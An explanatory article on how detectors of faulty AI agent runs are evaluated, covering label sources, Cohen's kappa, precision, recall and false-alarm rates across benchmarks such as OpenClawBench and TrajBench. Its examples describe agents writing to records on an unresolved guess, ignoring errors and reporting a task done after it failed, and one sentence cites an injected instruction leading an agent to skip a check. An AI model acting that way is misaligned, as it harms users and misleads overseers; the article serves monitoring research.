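# Evaluating anomaly detectors for AI agent runs: precision, recall, false alarms, onset location and threshold calibration

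## What an anomalous agent run is, and what a detector outputs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It searches a database, edits a file or sends an email, reads what comes back, and picks the next action. A run, also called a trajectory or a trace, is the complete ordered record of this process, from the task to the last step. Each step in a run has three parts: the agent's reasoning, its action and the response it receives. In *OpenClawBench*, a large collection of labelled runs, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write a step as s_t = (h_t, a_t, r_t), where h is the reasoning, a is the action and r is the response. A run is then the sequence s_1, …, s_T.

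An anomaly is a fault in how the agent carried out the run, as defined by a labelling guide, even if the task succeeded. A detector is a model or rule that reads a run, or its beginning, and outputs a verdict or a score. Evaluating a detector means comparing its output with reference labels, which record what people or a program have already decided went wrong.

The demand for detectors comes mostly from organisations that operate agents in bulk. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding assistant at Meta that thousands of developers use, and found misbehaviour in about 29% of some 42,900 runs, as counted by language-model classifiers, which are themselves detectors. Meta wanted to reduce how often developers had to step in and steer the agent by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) points out that a deployment can produce thousands of runs a day,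 far too many for people to read. Agent builders also want detectors for debugging. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a concurrency bug that left little trace in the agent's final answer and that reviewers found only by comparing runs. Security teams want detectors too, but often see less of the run than anyone else. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for that setting, uses only the tool calls because the prompts and the reasoning may be confidential.

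### A ten-step example

The following run is invented. A support agent receives a ticket from a customer, Maria Keller, whose account is number 2047.

| Step | Reasoning and action | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the ticket | "Please change my delivery address to 14 Mill Lane and email me a confirmation." The ticket has an email address but no account number |
| 2 | Looks up the rules for address changes | Identify the account before changing it |
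| 3 | Searches for "Maria Keller" | Two accounts: 2041 and 2047 |
| 4 | Guesses that 2041 is the right one, since it comes first in the list, and opens it | Record of account 2041 |
| 5 | Checks that the new address exists | Valid address |
| 6 | Writes the new address to account 2041 | Update successful |
| 7 | Reads account 2041 back | New address on file |
| 8 | Fills in the confirmation template | Draft ready |
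| 9 | Sends the confirmation for 2041 to the email address in the ticket | Error: this email address belongs to account 2047 |
| 10 | Reports that the address change is complete | End of run |

### Failed, faulty, unsafe, unusual

When people say an agent "went wrong", they can mean at least four things: the task failed, the process was faulty, the agent did something unsafe, or the run merely looked odd. These categories overlap but are not interchangeable.

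Benchmarks usually use an automatic check on the end state to decide whether a task failed. The invented run would fail a check that compares the customer database with the correct one, but it would pass a laxer check that looks only for a successful address update and a closing message. If the guess at step 4 had been right, the run would have passed every check and the customer would have been happy, but the agent would still have written to somebody's record without knowing whose it was.

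Liu and colleagues call this the outcome–process gap and try to measure it. They ran agents built on six open-weight models through tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use with automatic task checks. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the check, their automatic labelling protocol marked 2,904 (9.33%) as anomalous. The share was 92.7% among the 1,904 passing runs that a simple scoring rule had put in its high-risk group, based on many writes, errors and expressions of uncertainty. It works out at about 4% among the other passing runs. The labelling model received the risk group as part of its input, so the 92.7% is weaker evidence for the scoring rule than it would be if the labels were independent.

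A run can also fail without being anomalous. The labelling guide for OpenClawBench warns against inferring an anomaly from a failed task, since a tool may have been unavailable or the task badly specified. The dataset offers little evidence of how often this happens, because only 129 of its 31,264 runs failed.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 command-line runs of coding agents, 610 of them successful. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. *StateMirror* (2026) reports hallucinated tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the environment, in 46.6% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of successful ones. So faults are more common in failed runs, but a detector that only predicted task failure would be a poor detector of faults.

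The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a fault. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They had a language model judge each run on six points, such as whether the agent obeyed company policy and reported data accurately. They counted a successful run as corrupt if it had at least one violation, and 27–78% of successful runs did.

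An example from Sharma and colleagues shows how strict a standard can be. An airline's agent, asked to find and cancel a customer's duplicate bookings, cancels the right two and gets full marks on the benchmark. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks the run against them. It finds four stylistic slips, including a remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense", four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, and a failure to check that the cancellations had gone through. The missing check matters because tool calls can fail silently, but the remark about the itinerary probably doesn't. With standards this varied, 9% and 78% are best read as measures of different quantities.

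An unsafe action is different from a faulty process. An agent that reads the same file five times has a faulty process but harms nobody. If an agent competently carries out a harmful request, its process may have no fault, at least under a guide that looks for ignored errors and unsupported guesses. A risky kind of action is also not a fault in itself. The support agent is meant to write to customers' accounts, and step 6 is wrong only because of what the agent had failed to settle beforehand.

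The remaining case is the merely unusual run, for which the word "anomaly" can be misleading. In statistics, an anomaly is anything that departs from the common pattern, and some detectors work on that principle. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (Gaikwad, van der Aalst and Park, 2026) describes the standard method for records of business processes. A neural network learns to compress records and rebuild them. It rebuilds common sequences well and rare ones badly, and the method flags any record with a large rebuilding error. As a result, it also flags rare sequences that break no rule. The paper's remedy is to train the network on explicit rules as well, so that it learns to rebuild rare but legitimate sequences.

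The reverse error may be worse for agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) observes that a step the agent leaves out barely changes the shape of a run, because the remaining text and tool use are ordinary. In the invented run, for example, the agent searches, reads, writes, reads back and sends an email, and thousands of correct address changes would have the same outline.

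### Two lists of anomaly types

Liu and colleagues sort anomalies into five types. The counts in the table come from the automatic labels on their test set, which has 391 anomalous runs.

| Type | What happens in the run | Test runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability-gap overcommitment | The agent meets signs that it lacks a needed capability, or meets errors, and escalates without justification | 202 |
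| Write under unresolved ambiguity | The agent commits or writes before settling a key ambiguity | 134 |
| Weak-evidence commitment | The agent commits strongly on thin evidence | 33 |
| Premature external write | The agent changes something outside itself, such as a file, before it has enough grounding or verification | 12 |
| Error-ignored escalation | The agent sees an error, ignores it and moves on to riskier actions | 10 |

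The first two types make up 86% of the anomalies, so a detector can score well on this dataset while missing nearly all anomalies of the other three types. The list began with eight candidates, but the final version leaves out corrupted memory or state, breakdowns between parallel agents, and a catch-all for mishandled ambiguity.

When two mechanisms occur in one run, the guide gives priority to the earlier one that causes or enables the problem. The invented run therefore counts as a write under unresolved ambiguity, even though the agent also ignores an error at the end. Liu and colleagues list some boundary cases. In one, a user asks for compound interest without naming the compounding period, and the agent assumes annual compounding and tells the user so. This could count as either an unresolved ambiguity or competent work.

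The other list comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, a detector paper with the same first author. It has three types, two of them with sub-cases:

- Task failure: the agent does not complete the task, either because it acts on flawed reasoning or because it executes a wrong action, such as a call with invalid parameters.
- Process inefficiency: the agent completes the task with redundant steps. Formally, a run T is inefficient if some shorter run T′ reaches the same outcome, |T′| < |T|.
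- Unwarranted continuation: the agent fails to stop, either because it doesn't recognise that the task is impossible and invents a plan, or because it carries on after the task is done.

If the definition of inefficiency were taken literally, many good runs would count as anomalous, because a run can often be done in fewer steps. *TrajAD* avoided this problem by inserting loops and detours into good runs, so the inefficient runs were known.

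The two lists differ in what they count as an anomaly. Task failure is an anomaly type in *TrajAD*, while OpenClawBench treats the outcome only as context. A pointless loop that harms nothing is an anomaly in *TrajAD* but has no obvious place among OpenClawBench's five types. The invented run is anomalous under both, but under *TrajAD* it is a task failure caused by flawed reasoning. A detector trained on one list and tested on the other would lose points because the definitions differ, even if it analyzed the runs correctly.

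### Verdicts, scores, steps and types

The simplest output is a verdict, normal or anomalous. A detector may also give the type of anomaly. The one at Meta returns a yes or no and the names of the misbehaviours it found. A detector may also identify the onset step, where the anomaly begins. *TrajAD* outputs a pair (c, l), where c is the verdict and l is the number of the first wrong step, left empty for a normal run. In the invented run, l could be 4, where the agent guesses, or 6, where it does the damage, depending on how one defines "begins".

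Some detectors output a score instead. *LumiMAS* (2025), which monitors groups of cooperating agents, applies the rebuilding method to features such as execution time and the number of tokens, and treats a high error as a possible anomaly. Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold, the value above which the detector raises an alarm. If the invented run scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 produces an alarm and a threshold of 0.8 does not. On some scales, a lower score is worse. AgentPex gives 100 to a run without violations and gave the airline run 85, so it would need an alarm for scores below the threshold.

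A detector that doesn't output a score has no threshold to adjust. The one that Liu and colleagues trained for OpenClawBench outputs a single symbol, for "normal" or for one of the five anomaly types, and anything other than "normal" counts as an alarm. If it raises too many alarms, the user has to retrain it or change its prompt.

Results also depend on the base rate, the share of runs that are anomalous. In the OpenClawBench test set, it is 14.8% by the automatic labels. Human annotators reviewed 300 runs from that set, 50 from each of the six models, and settled on 25 (8.3%) as anomalous. *TrajAD*'s dataset pairs every faulty run with its sound original, which fixes the base rate at 50%. A detector that called every run normal would find no anomalies, but it would be right about 85% of the time on the OpenClawBench test set by the automatic labels, and 50% of the time on *TrajAD*'s dataset.

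### Checking after the run and during it

A detector can read the finished run, or read the run so far while the agent is still working. The *TrajAD* detector reads the run so far at fixed intervals. If it finds an anomaly, it halts the agent, which returns to the state before the faulty step and tries again. Nanda and colleagues let the agent continue while the detector runs in the background, and insert corrective advice into the conversation when a result arrives.

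The two jobs differ in difficulty because the detector has different evidence for each. At the end of the invented run, it has the error message from step 9, which makes the anomaly obvious. After step 5, it has only the agent's passing guess between two accounts. But an alarm at that point would prevent the wrong write, whereas an alarm after step 10 can only prompt somebody to repair it.

Zhao and colleagues describe a real run with the same structure. At step 2 a coding agent tried to enter a project folder. The command failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23.

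They also tested how well a language model could catch such failures live, by showing it only the opening part of each run and asking whether the run was already past recovery. With only the task's name as context, the model caught 18.2% of the cases that were past recovery. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The largest gains were on faults that can be seen only by checking the run against a requirement, such as an ignored instruction, where the share caught rose from 3% to 22%.

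## Where the reference labels come from

Any mistake in the reference labels carries over into a detector's score. Good labels are hard to get because reading runs is slow and two careful people can disagree about the same run. Dataset builders have three ways of getting labels, which they often combine: planting an error at a known point in a good run, having a language model judge runs that agents produced in the ordinary way, or having people read the runs. A model or program gives automatic labels, or silver labels, to a large set of runs, while people give or check human-audited labels, or gold labels, usually on a much smaller set.

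### Planting an error in a good run

TrajBench, the dataset behind the *TrajAD* detector, gets its anomalies by planting them. Liu and colleagues took their good runs from AgentBank, a collection of expert runs for training agents. The runs cover 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. The construction had four steps:

1. A language model checked 37,625 seed runs and kept the 34,436 whose reasoning held together.
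2. In each of these, the builders chose a step t, preferring the middle of the run to the beginning, and altered it.
3. A strong language model wrote the rest of the run from the altered step onwards, under instructions to stay consistent with the error.
4. The builders labelled the new run "anomaly" with t as the location, and labelled the original run "normal".

The alteration depended on the type of anomaly. For a task failure, the builders replaced sound reasoning with a mistaken belief, or changed the action so that it called the wrong tool or passed an invalid parameter. For an inefficient process, they inserted a loop or a detour that left the result unchanged. For unwarranted continuation, they either removed a tool that the task needed, so that the agent made up a plan when it should have reported the problem, or inserted a message that the task was complete and told the agent to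 ignore it.

The invented address-change run from the previous section could have been produced this way. In a good version of that run, the agent searches at step 4 for the email address in the ticket and finds account 2047. To plant an error, one would replace the reasoning at step 4 with "2041 comes first in the list, so it is the right one" and have a model write steps 5 to 10. The label would be step 4, and nobody would have to read the run to assign it.

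The process produced 31,742 anomalous runs. The remaining attempts failed because the model refused or returned badly formatted text. Liu and colleagues paired each anomalous run with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs. About a third of the anomalies belong to each of the three types. People then checked a random sample of 500, with 100 from each of the five areas. They agreed with the recorded category in 96.2% of cases and with the recorded step in 94.5%.

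So the labels mostly describe correctly what the builders did to the runs, but it is less clear whether the runs resemble what goes wrong in practice. One reason for doubt is the instruction to stay consistent with the error, which makes the agent in a planted run continue with its mistake. A real agent that opened account 2041 might notice the mistake a step later and go back. Zhao and colleagues found recoveries in 71% of the successful command-line runs they annotated.

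The runs may also contain clues that have nothing to do with the error. In an anomalous run, everything after step t comes from the model that wrote the completions, while the paired normal run is an expert run from start to finish. A detector could learn to recognise the switch to that model, or learn that errors tend to occur in the middle of a run. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this in early tests, where models often named the right step without identifying what was wrong.

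The normal half of the dataset also has a weakness, because its labels depend on the language model that filtered the seeds. The model discarded 3,189 runs whose reasoning it classified as unsound. Those runs were probably the closest the collection had to natural errors, and the builders used artificial errors instead.

### Having a language model judge natural runs

OpenClawBench uses runs as the agents produced them, which avoids artificial errors but means that nobody knows in advance which runs are faulty. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large reasoning model, to label the runs. They split the labelling into stages because they considered a single judgement unreliable. The model would otherwise have to decide whether a run was anomalous, name the type of anomaly, cite the evidence, find the onset and check that its answers were consistent, all in one pass.

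The six agent models' logs differ in layout and tool names, so a program first converts them to a common format. The program also tags each step with a category, such as read, external write or query. People checked these tags on a sample of 100 steps and found one wrong.

The program then computes a risk score from weighted signals. Each external write adds 2.2 points, for instance, and each write that the agent makes while uncertain adds 3. It also picks out candidate onset steps, such as the first write or the first sign of an error. The labelling model receives all of this along with the run and the result of the task check. It then works through four stages:

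- Stage A is triage. The model decides whether the run deserves a closer look, and errs on the side of including it.
- Stage B1 decides whether the run is anomalous and, if so, which type it belongs to. The model must choose from the fixed list and cite steps as evidence. If no type has enough support, the run goes to a review pile.
- Stage B2 fills in the details, including the onset, the span of faulty steps, the severity and whether the agent could still have recovered.
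- Stage C checks that the answers are consistent with each other and with the run, and that the verdict doesn't rest on the task outcome alone.

A program repairs small structural mistakes. For example, if the only problem is an onset without support, it deletes the onset and keeps the rest. If a label contradicts the run, the program sends the run to review without attempting a repair. Of 31,264 runs, 29,884 (95.6%) passed without repair, 514 passed after repair and 866 went to review.

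Detectors train on a later set of labels instead of these. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the runs again and released only those it labelled with high confidence this time. That left 26,503 runs, 23,857 for training detectors and 2,646 for testing them.

The relabelling changed verdicts as well as the size of the dataset. About 14.7% of the released runs, or roughly 3,900, are anomalous. The staged protocol had marked 2,904 of the runs that passed the task check as anomalous, and only 129 runs failed the check, so it can't have marked more than 3,033 in all. Since filtering can only remove runs, the later pass must have changed at least 800 or so verdicts from normal to anomalous. The finding that 9.33% of successful runs were anomalous therefore seems to be based on more lenient labels than the ones detectors train and test on.

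A second pass by the same model is also not independent of the first. It can catch verdicts that change between passes, but if the model consistently mislabels some kind of behaviour, it will do so both times, perhaps with high confidence. A detector trained on these labels can learn the same error, and a test that uses them would count the error as correct.

The confidence filter also probably makes the test set easier than the full set of runs that the agents produced. About 15% of the original runs are missing from the released set, mostly ones that were hard for the model to classify. An operator who installs a detector can't leave those runs out.

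### Two people reading the same 300 runs

To check the automatic labels, Liu and colleagues hand-labelled Gold-300, a sample of 300 runs from the test set, with 50 from each of the six agent models. Two annotators labelled every run as normal or as one of the five anomaly types, without seeing each other's labels or the automatic ones. Blind labelling is slower than confirming existing labels, but it prevents those labels from influencing the annotators.

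The annotators disagreed about whether 22 runs contained an anomaly and about the type of anomaly in four others. Written rules settled 18 of these 26 disagreements, and Annotator A reviewed the remaining eight. This is a weakness because a third person would have been more independent. In the final labels, 25 runs are anomalous and 275 are normal.

Some of the annotation rules draw fine distinctions. When an agent answered a question from memory instead of using its tools, the annotators treated this as normal if the fact was stable, such as the text of a statute, and the task didn't ask for verification. When an agent created a file with clearly marked placeholders and then asked the user for the missing details, they counted this as an anomaly because the agent had already written the file. When a reply opened by admitting that web search was down but went on to list specific names, some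 of them not real, they judged it by the list and gave little weight to the admission.

One could reasonably decide each of these the other way, and Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions might give some of them their own types. Another difficulty is deciding how much of a caveat is enough. With equally thin evidence, an agent may tell the user that it couldn't check a claim, or it may note this only in its private reasoning and give an answer without a caveat, so the user doesn't find out.

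The final human labels matched the automatic ones on 280 of 300 runs (93.3%). In all 20 mismatches, the model had flagged a run that people considered normal. It missed none of the 25 anomalies, although it gave five of them a different type than people did.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a different audit, in which the automatic labels matched the human verdict on 288 of 300 runs (96.0%). Of the 12 mismatches, ten were false flags and two were misses. That audit sampled 43 to 59 runs per agent model, spread across risk groups. Because the two audits used different samples, the fall from 96.0% to 93.3% doesn't show that the labels got worse, but the older figure no longer describes the dataset.

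The older audit gives some idea of the model's errors. Its false flags were mainly on replies in which the agent answered from memory and said that it couldn't verify the answer. Others were on runs in which the agent briefly wondered what the user meant, without any effect on the reply, because the model was more likely than people to treat a passing doubt as an unresolved ambiguity.

### Why 92.7% agreement gives a kappa of 0.621

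The two annotators of Gold-300 agreed on 278 of 300 runs about whether there was an anomaly, which is 92.7%. That sounds high, but most runs are normal, and two people who both call nearly everything normal will agree most of the time even if they never pick out the same faulty run. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate one would expect by chance, if each annotator kept the same number of flags but scattered them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

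Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621. Only one set of counts fits both this figure and the 278 agreements:

| | Lenient annotator: anomalous | Lenient annotator: normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict annotator: anomalous | 21 | 22 | 43 |
| Strict annotator: normal | 0 | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

The chance that both would flag a given run at random is 43/300 × 21/300, or about 0.010. The chance that both would pass it is 257/300 × 279/300, or about 0.797. Adding these gives p_e = 0.807, so the annotators could have agreed on about 81% of runs by chance alone. They agreed on 92.7%, which is about 12.0 points better than chance out of a possible 19.3, a ratio of about 0.62.

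The same 92.7% agreement would mean much more in a balanced dataset. If each annotator had flagged half of the runs, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.853. Someone who called all 300 runs normal without reading them would agree with the strict annotator on 257 runs (85.7%), but kappa would be zero.

The lower figure reflects real disagreement. Of the 43 runs that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged fewer than half. In all 22 disputes, the same annotator flagged the run and the other did not, which suggests a difference in strictness more than careless reading. The strict annotator labeled 14.3% of the runs anomalous, and the lenient annotator labeled 7.0%. The final figure is 8.3%, so most disputes were settled in the lenient annotator's favor.

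This makes the automatic labels look slightly better. The model flagged 45 of the 300 runs, close to the strict annotator's 43, and some of its 20 false flags may be runs that one of the two people would also have flagged. Its kappa against the final human labels is 0.68, a little above the kappa between the two people. Raw agreement would hardly have shown any of this, because a labeller who called every run normal would match the final labels on 275 runs (91.7%), only five fewer than the model.

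Gold-300 is small, though, and has only 25 anomalies, so chance could affect these results. The 8.3% anomaly rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 12%. The model missed no anomalies among the 255 runs it had labelled normal, but a true miss rate of about 1% could easily produce the same result. At that rate, it would miss about 20 anomalies in the full test set.

The sample also comes only from runs that had passed the confidence filter, so the audit can't show how people would have labelled the discarded ones. The annotators had co-written the paper and used the same written guide as the model. Their agreement with the model is evidence that it applied the guide much as they did, but it doesn't show whether an outside operator would want an alarm for the same runs.

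### Looking for the rare types

The anomalies in Gold-300 belong to only three of the five types. Liu and colleagues therefore audited another 140 runs outside Gold-300, choosing them by automatic label so that each type would appear at least 20 times. The test set had too few examples of two rare types, so 24 of the runs come from the training set. Two annotators again worked blind, and adjudication settled their disagreements.

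| Automatic label | Runs | People agreed on normal or anomalous | People also agreed on the type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability-gap overcommitment | 25 | 22 | 21 |
| Write under unresolved ambiguity | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Weak-evidence commitment | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Premature external write | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Error-ignored escalation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Normal | 25 | 25 | – |

People upheld 128 of the model's 140 verdicts, and all 12 mismatches were again false flags. They upheld the basic verdict at least as often for rare types as for common ones, and they upheld every case of an ignored error. That type may be easier to recognise because the error message appears in the run. Before adjudication, the annotators agreed on 118 runs (84.3%). This rate is lower than in Gold-300, as expected, because this set has fewer plainly normal runs, which are easy to agree on.

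People upheld a much larger share of the model's flags in the 140-run audit (103 of 115, or 90%) than in Gold-300 (25 of 45, or 56%). The mix of types can't explain much of this gap, because people upheld 42 of 50 flags for even the two most common types in the 140-run audit. A gap this large is also unlikely to be due to chance. People may become readier to see an anomaly after reading many others, and more inclined to give the agent the benefit of the doubt when most of the runs they read are normal.

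Gold-300 is better for estimating how often a flag is right in ordinary use, because nobody chose its runs for their labels. The 140-run audit is better for comparing the types. It can't give a base rate, because its builders fixed the proportions, and its 25 runs labelled normal are too few to show much about missed anomalies.

### Audits of other datasets

Five reviewers audited the whole dataset in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which was feasible because it has only 1,000 runs. The labels are "safe" and "unsafe". Like TrajBench, ATBench contains planted problems, but language models generate the entire run, including the tools' responses. A planner first picks where the risk comes from, how the agent will fail and what harm will follow. In one example, a hidden instruction in material the agent reads leads it to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel.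 ATBench also includes safe variants of the same scenarios, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly.

The reviewers changed 5 of the 1,000 safe/unsafe labels (0.5%) and 165 of the 1,491 finer labels (about 11%). They ended with 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs. Each unsafe run has three finer labels, one each for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm. The changes affected 129 of the unsafe runs, or about a quarter.

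The contrast makes sense because the planner had set in advance whether a run would be unsafe, and a reader could usually confirm that it was. The finer labels require a choice among 8 sources, 14 ways of failing and 10 harms, and several may fit the same run. The guide's rule is to choose the one most central to the chain of causes, but readers can disagree about which one that is. A low error rate for a dataset's verdicts therefore doesn't show that its labels for types are accurate, or its labels for onset steps, which ATBench doesn't have.

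Li and colleagues describe this audit as a correction pass before release, separate from their study of agreement between annotators. Its 5 corrections in 1,000 don't measure the same thing as the 20 mismatches in 300 from Gold-300. A reviewer who corrects existing labels may let a doubtful one stand, whereas two people who label from scratch will reveal the doubt by disagreeing.

The audit of *AgentDrift* covered 1,200 runs. *AgentDrift* rejected an early labelling protocol after inspecting it, which shows that an audit can rule out a whole labelling method as well as individual labels. *ScopeJudge* has only 100 runs but five graders for every tool call, so its labels can distinguish a clear violation from one that splits the graders three to two.

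*ScopeJudge* also keeps violations at their natural rate of 7.7%, close to the 8.3% in Gold-300 and far from the even split in TrajBench and ATBench. A natural rate represents a detector's task more realistically, but it leaves few violations to study, and a grader who never reported a violation would still be right 92.3% of the time.

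## Precision, recall and false-alarm rate for whole runs

Assuming the reference labels are correct, we can score a detector on whole runs by counting results. Each run is anomalous or normal, and the detector either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible results. Their counts form the confusion table.

Liu and colleagues trained a detector for OpenClawBench by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on their automatic labels. As a worked example, the table sorts the detector's verdicts on the test split.

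| | Detector flags the run | Detector passes the run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous run | 318 hits (true positives, TP) | 73 misses (false negatives, FN) | 391 |
| Normal run | 164 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 2,091 correct passes (true negatives, TN) | 2,255 |
| Total | 482 | 2,164 | 2,646 |

### The formulas

- Precision, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged runs that are anomalous. Here it is 318/482 = 0.660.
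- Recall, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags: 318/391 = 0.813.
- The false-alarm rate, F = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of normal runs that it flags: 164/2,255 = 7.3%.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) combines precision and recall into one number, and lies nearer the lower of the two. It also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 636/873 = 0.729.

Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the same 164 false alarms, but precision is measured over all alarms and the false-alarm rate over all sound runs. Precision matters to someone who has to read every alarm, because about a third of them are false. If agents stop at every alarm, the false-alarm rate matters more, since the detector would interrupt 7 in 100 sound runs.

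Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is less useful when most runs are normal. This detector's accuracy is 91.0%, only about six points higher than if it never flagged a run.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, and it depends heavily on how many classes there are. With two classes, the detector has an F1 of 0.729 for "anomalous" and 0.946 for "normal", so its macro-F1 is 0.837. OpenClawBench uses six classes ("normal" and five anomaly types), which lowers the macro-F1 of the same predictions to 0.403. Among the anomaly types, the F1 is 0.744 for capability-gap overcommitment, 0.525 for writes under unresolved ambiguity, 0.200 for weak-evidence commitment and zero for the other two.

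The detector never output either of those last two types, but it flagged 16 of the 22 runs that belong to them, with the wrong type. Those 16 are hits for an operator who only wants an alarm, but six-class macro-F1 counts none of them as correct.

Recall also varies by anomaly type. If any flag counts as a detection, the detector caught 93% of the capability-gap runs, 72% of the runs where the agent wrote before settling an ambiguity, and 52% of the weak-evidence runs. Overall recall reaches 81% because more than half of the test anomalies are capability-gap cases. The detector would probably miss more on a system whose agents mostly wrote before settling an ambiguity.

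### The same recall with nearly five times the false alarms

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same runs without task-specific training. It had the same recall, 0.813, but a precision of only 0.289. Their main comparison lists the share of runs each detector flagged rather than its false-alarm rate, but readers can calculate that rate.

Take N runs with a base rate of b. There are bN anomalous runs, and the detector flags RbN of them. Those hits make up a share P of all its flags, so it raises RbN/P flags in total, and RbN(1 − P)/P of them are false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − b)N normal runs gives

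F = R(1 − P)b / (P(1 − b))

For GPT-5.4, R = 0.813, P = 0.289 and b = 0.148, so F = 34.7%, or about 783 of the 2,255 normal runs. The fine-tuned Gemma detects the same number of anomalies with 164 false alarms. GPT-5.4's accuracy is about 68%, well below that of a detector that never flags anything.

The formula requires precision and recall for the anomalous class, and the base rate from the same test set. These values also give the share of runs flagged, Rb/P, which is useful for checking published figures. For Gemma 3 12B without fine-tuning, the results table lists a precision of 0.290, a recall of 0.518 and a flagged share of 49.9%. These can't all be right, because the first two imply that it flagged only 26% of runs. Its F1 of 0.372 is consistent with either share, since a detector that flagged 49.9% of runs with a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.81 would have the same F1. The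 larger share is more plausible because the same model, also without fine-tuning, flagged about 43% of the Gold-300 runs in a separate test. If so, its false-alarm rate on the full test split is around 44%.

The fine-tuned detector had an advantage over GPT-5.4 because it learned from about 9,800 runs labelled by the same model that labelled the test runs, while GPT-5.4 had only a minimal instruction. Some of the detector's gain must come from learning what this particular guide counts as an anomaly. The six-class scores (0.403 against 0.271) are even harder to compare, because 392 of GPT-5.4's answers used type names that weren't on the official list and so got no credit for the type.

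Liu and colleagues also used test-set F1 to compare training schedules and checkpoints, which favours the version they chose. This effect is probably small compared with the detector's 0.302 lead in F1 over GPT-5.4, since the training variants they report range only from 0.707 to 0.729. The detector also doesn't seem to depend on having seen a particular agent in training. When they retrained it without any runs by the agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, F1 on that agent's test runs was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when those runs were included.

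The training variants also show what F1 can hide. The weakest one learned from the natural mix of about one anomaly to six normal runs, and the final detector from a mix of about one to two. From their F1 scores and flagged shares, one can work out the errors:

| Training mix | F1 | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, about 1:6 | 0.707 | about 137 | about 74 | about 211 |
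| Rebalanced, about 1:2, with longer training | 0.729 | 73 | 164 | 237 |

The second detector has the higher F1 even though it makes more errors, because it has more hits and F1 ignores correct passes. An operator with few people to read alarms could reasonably prefer the first.

### What a useless detector scores on F1

A detector that flags every run has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). This is 0.257 at the 14.8% base rate of the OpenClawBench test split and 0.667 on a balanced set.

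This is the best F1 a detector can get if it ignores the run. If it flags runs at random with probability q, its F1 is on average about 2bq / (b + q), so it can raise its F1 just by flagging more runs.

GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.426 on OpenClawBench beats flagging every run, but the same score on a balanced set would be much worse than flagging every run. The baseline can also vary within one dataset. GPT-5.4 has an F1 of about 0.55 on runs by the DeepSeek-R1 agent and 0.22 on runs by the GLM-4.5-Air agent. Part of that gap comes from the share of anomalous runs, which is around 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 8% for GLM-4.5-Air. Flagging every run would score 0.33 on the first group and 0.15 on the second.

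*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested a model that behaved almost like this useless detector. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model not trained for this task, read 660 full runs and scored from 0 to 100 how likely each was to have failed. It gave 100 to 640 runs and 0 to the other 20. The 640 included all 64 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate was 100%. But because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, its precision works out at 0.90, recall at 0.97 and F1 at 0.93. Flagging every run would have given an F1 of 0.95. Asking the model for a plain yes or no didn't help, because it then called 99.1% of the runs failures.

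### *TrajAD* on a balanced test set

Liu and colleagues built the *TrajAD* detector by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on TrajBench. They held back 10% of the runs from each task for testing. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TrajAD* | 82.90 | 82.49 | 81.81 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.07 | 68.97 | 70.43 |
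| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.16 | 69.60 | 67.90 |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 68.64 | 64.66 | 64.20 |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 67.78 | 28.46 | 30.65 |

Two-class macro-F1 has a different baseline from F1. On a balanced set, flagging everything scores 66.7 on the anomalous class and zero on the normal class, so its macro-F1 is 33.3. Flipping a coin scores about 50. *TrajAD* scores well above both, and 11.4 points above the best untrained model. Small differences in the table are less meaningful than they seem, because the same model reached 85.31 when trained on 50,000 runs instead of the full set of about 60,000.

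The detector also did well on a kind of task it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues removed all runs in simulated physical environments from the training data, and macro-F1 on such runs was still 83.09, compared with 83.84 when they were included and 70.89 for the untrained model. The detector may have learned to recognise bad reasoning in general, or only the traces that planted errors leave in every domain.

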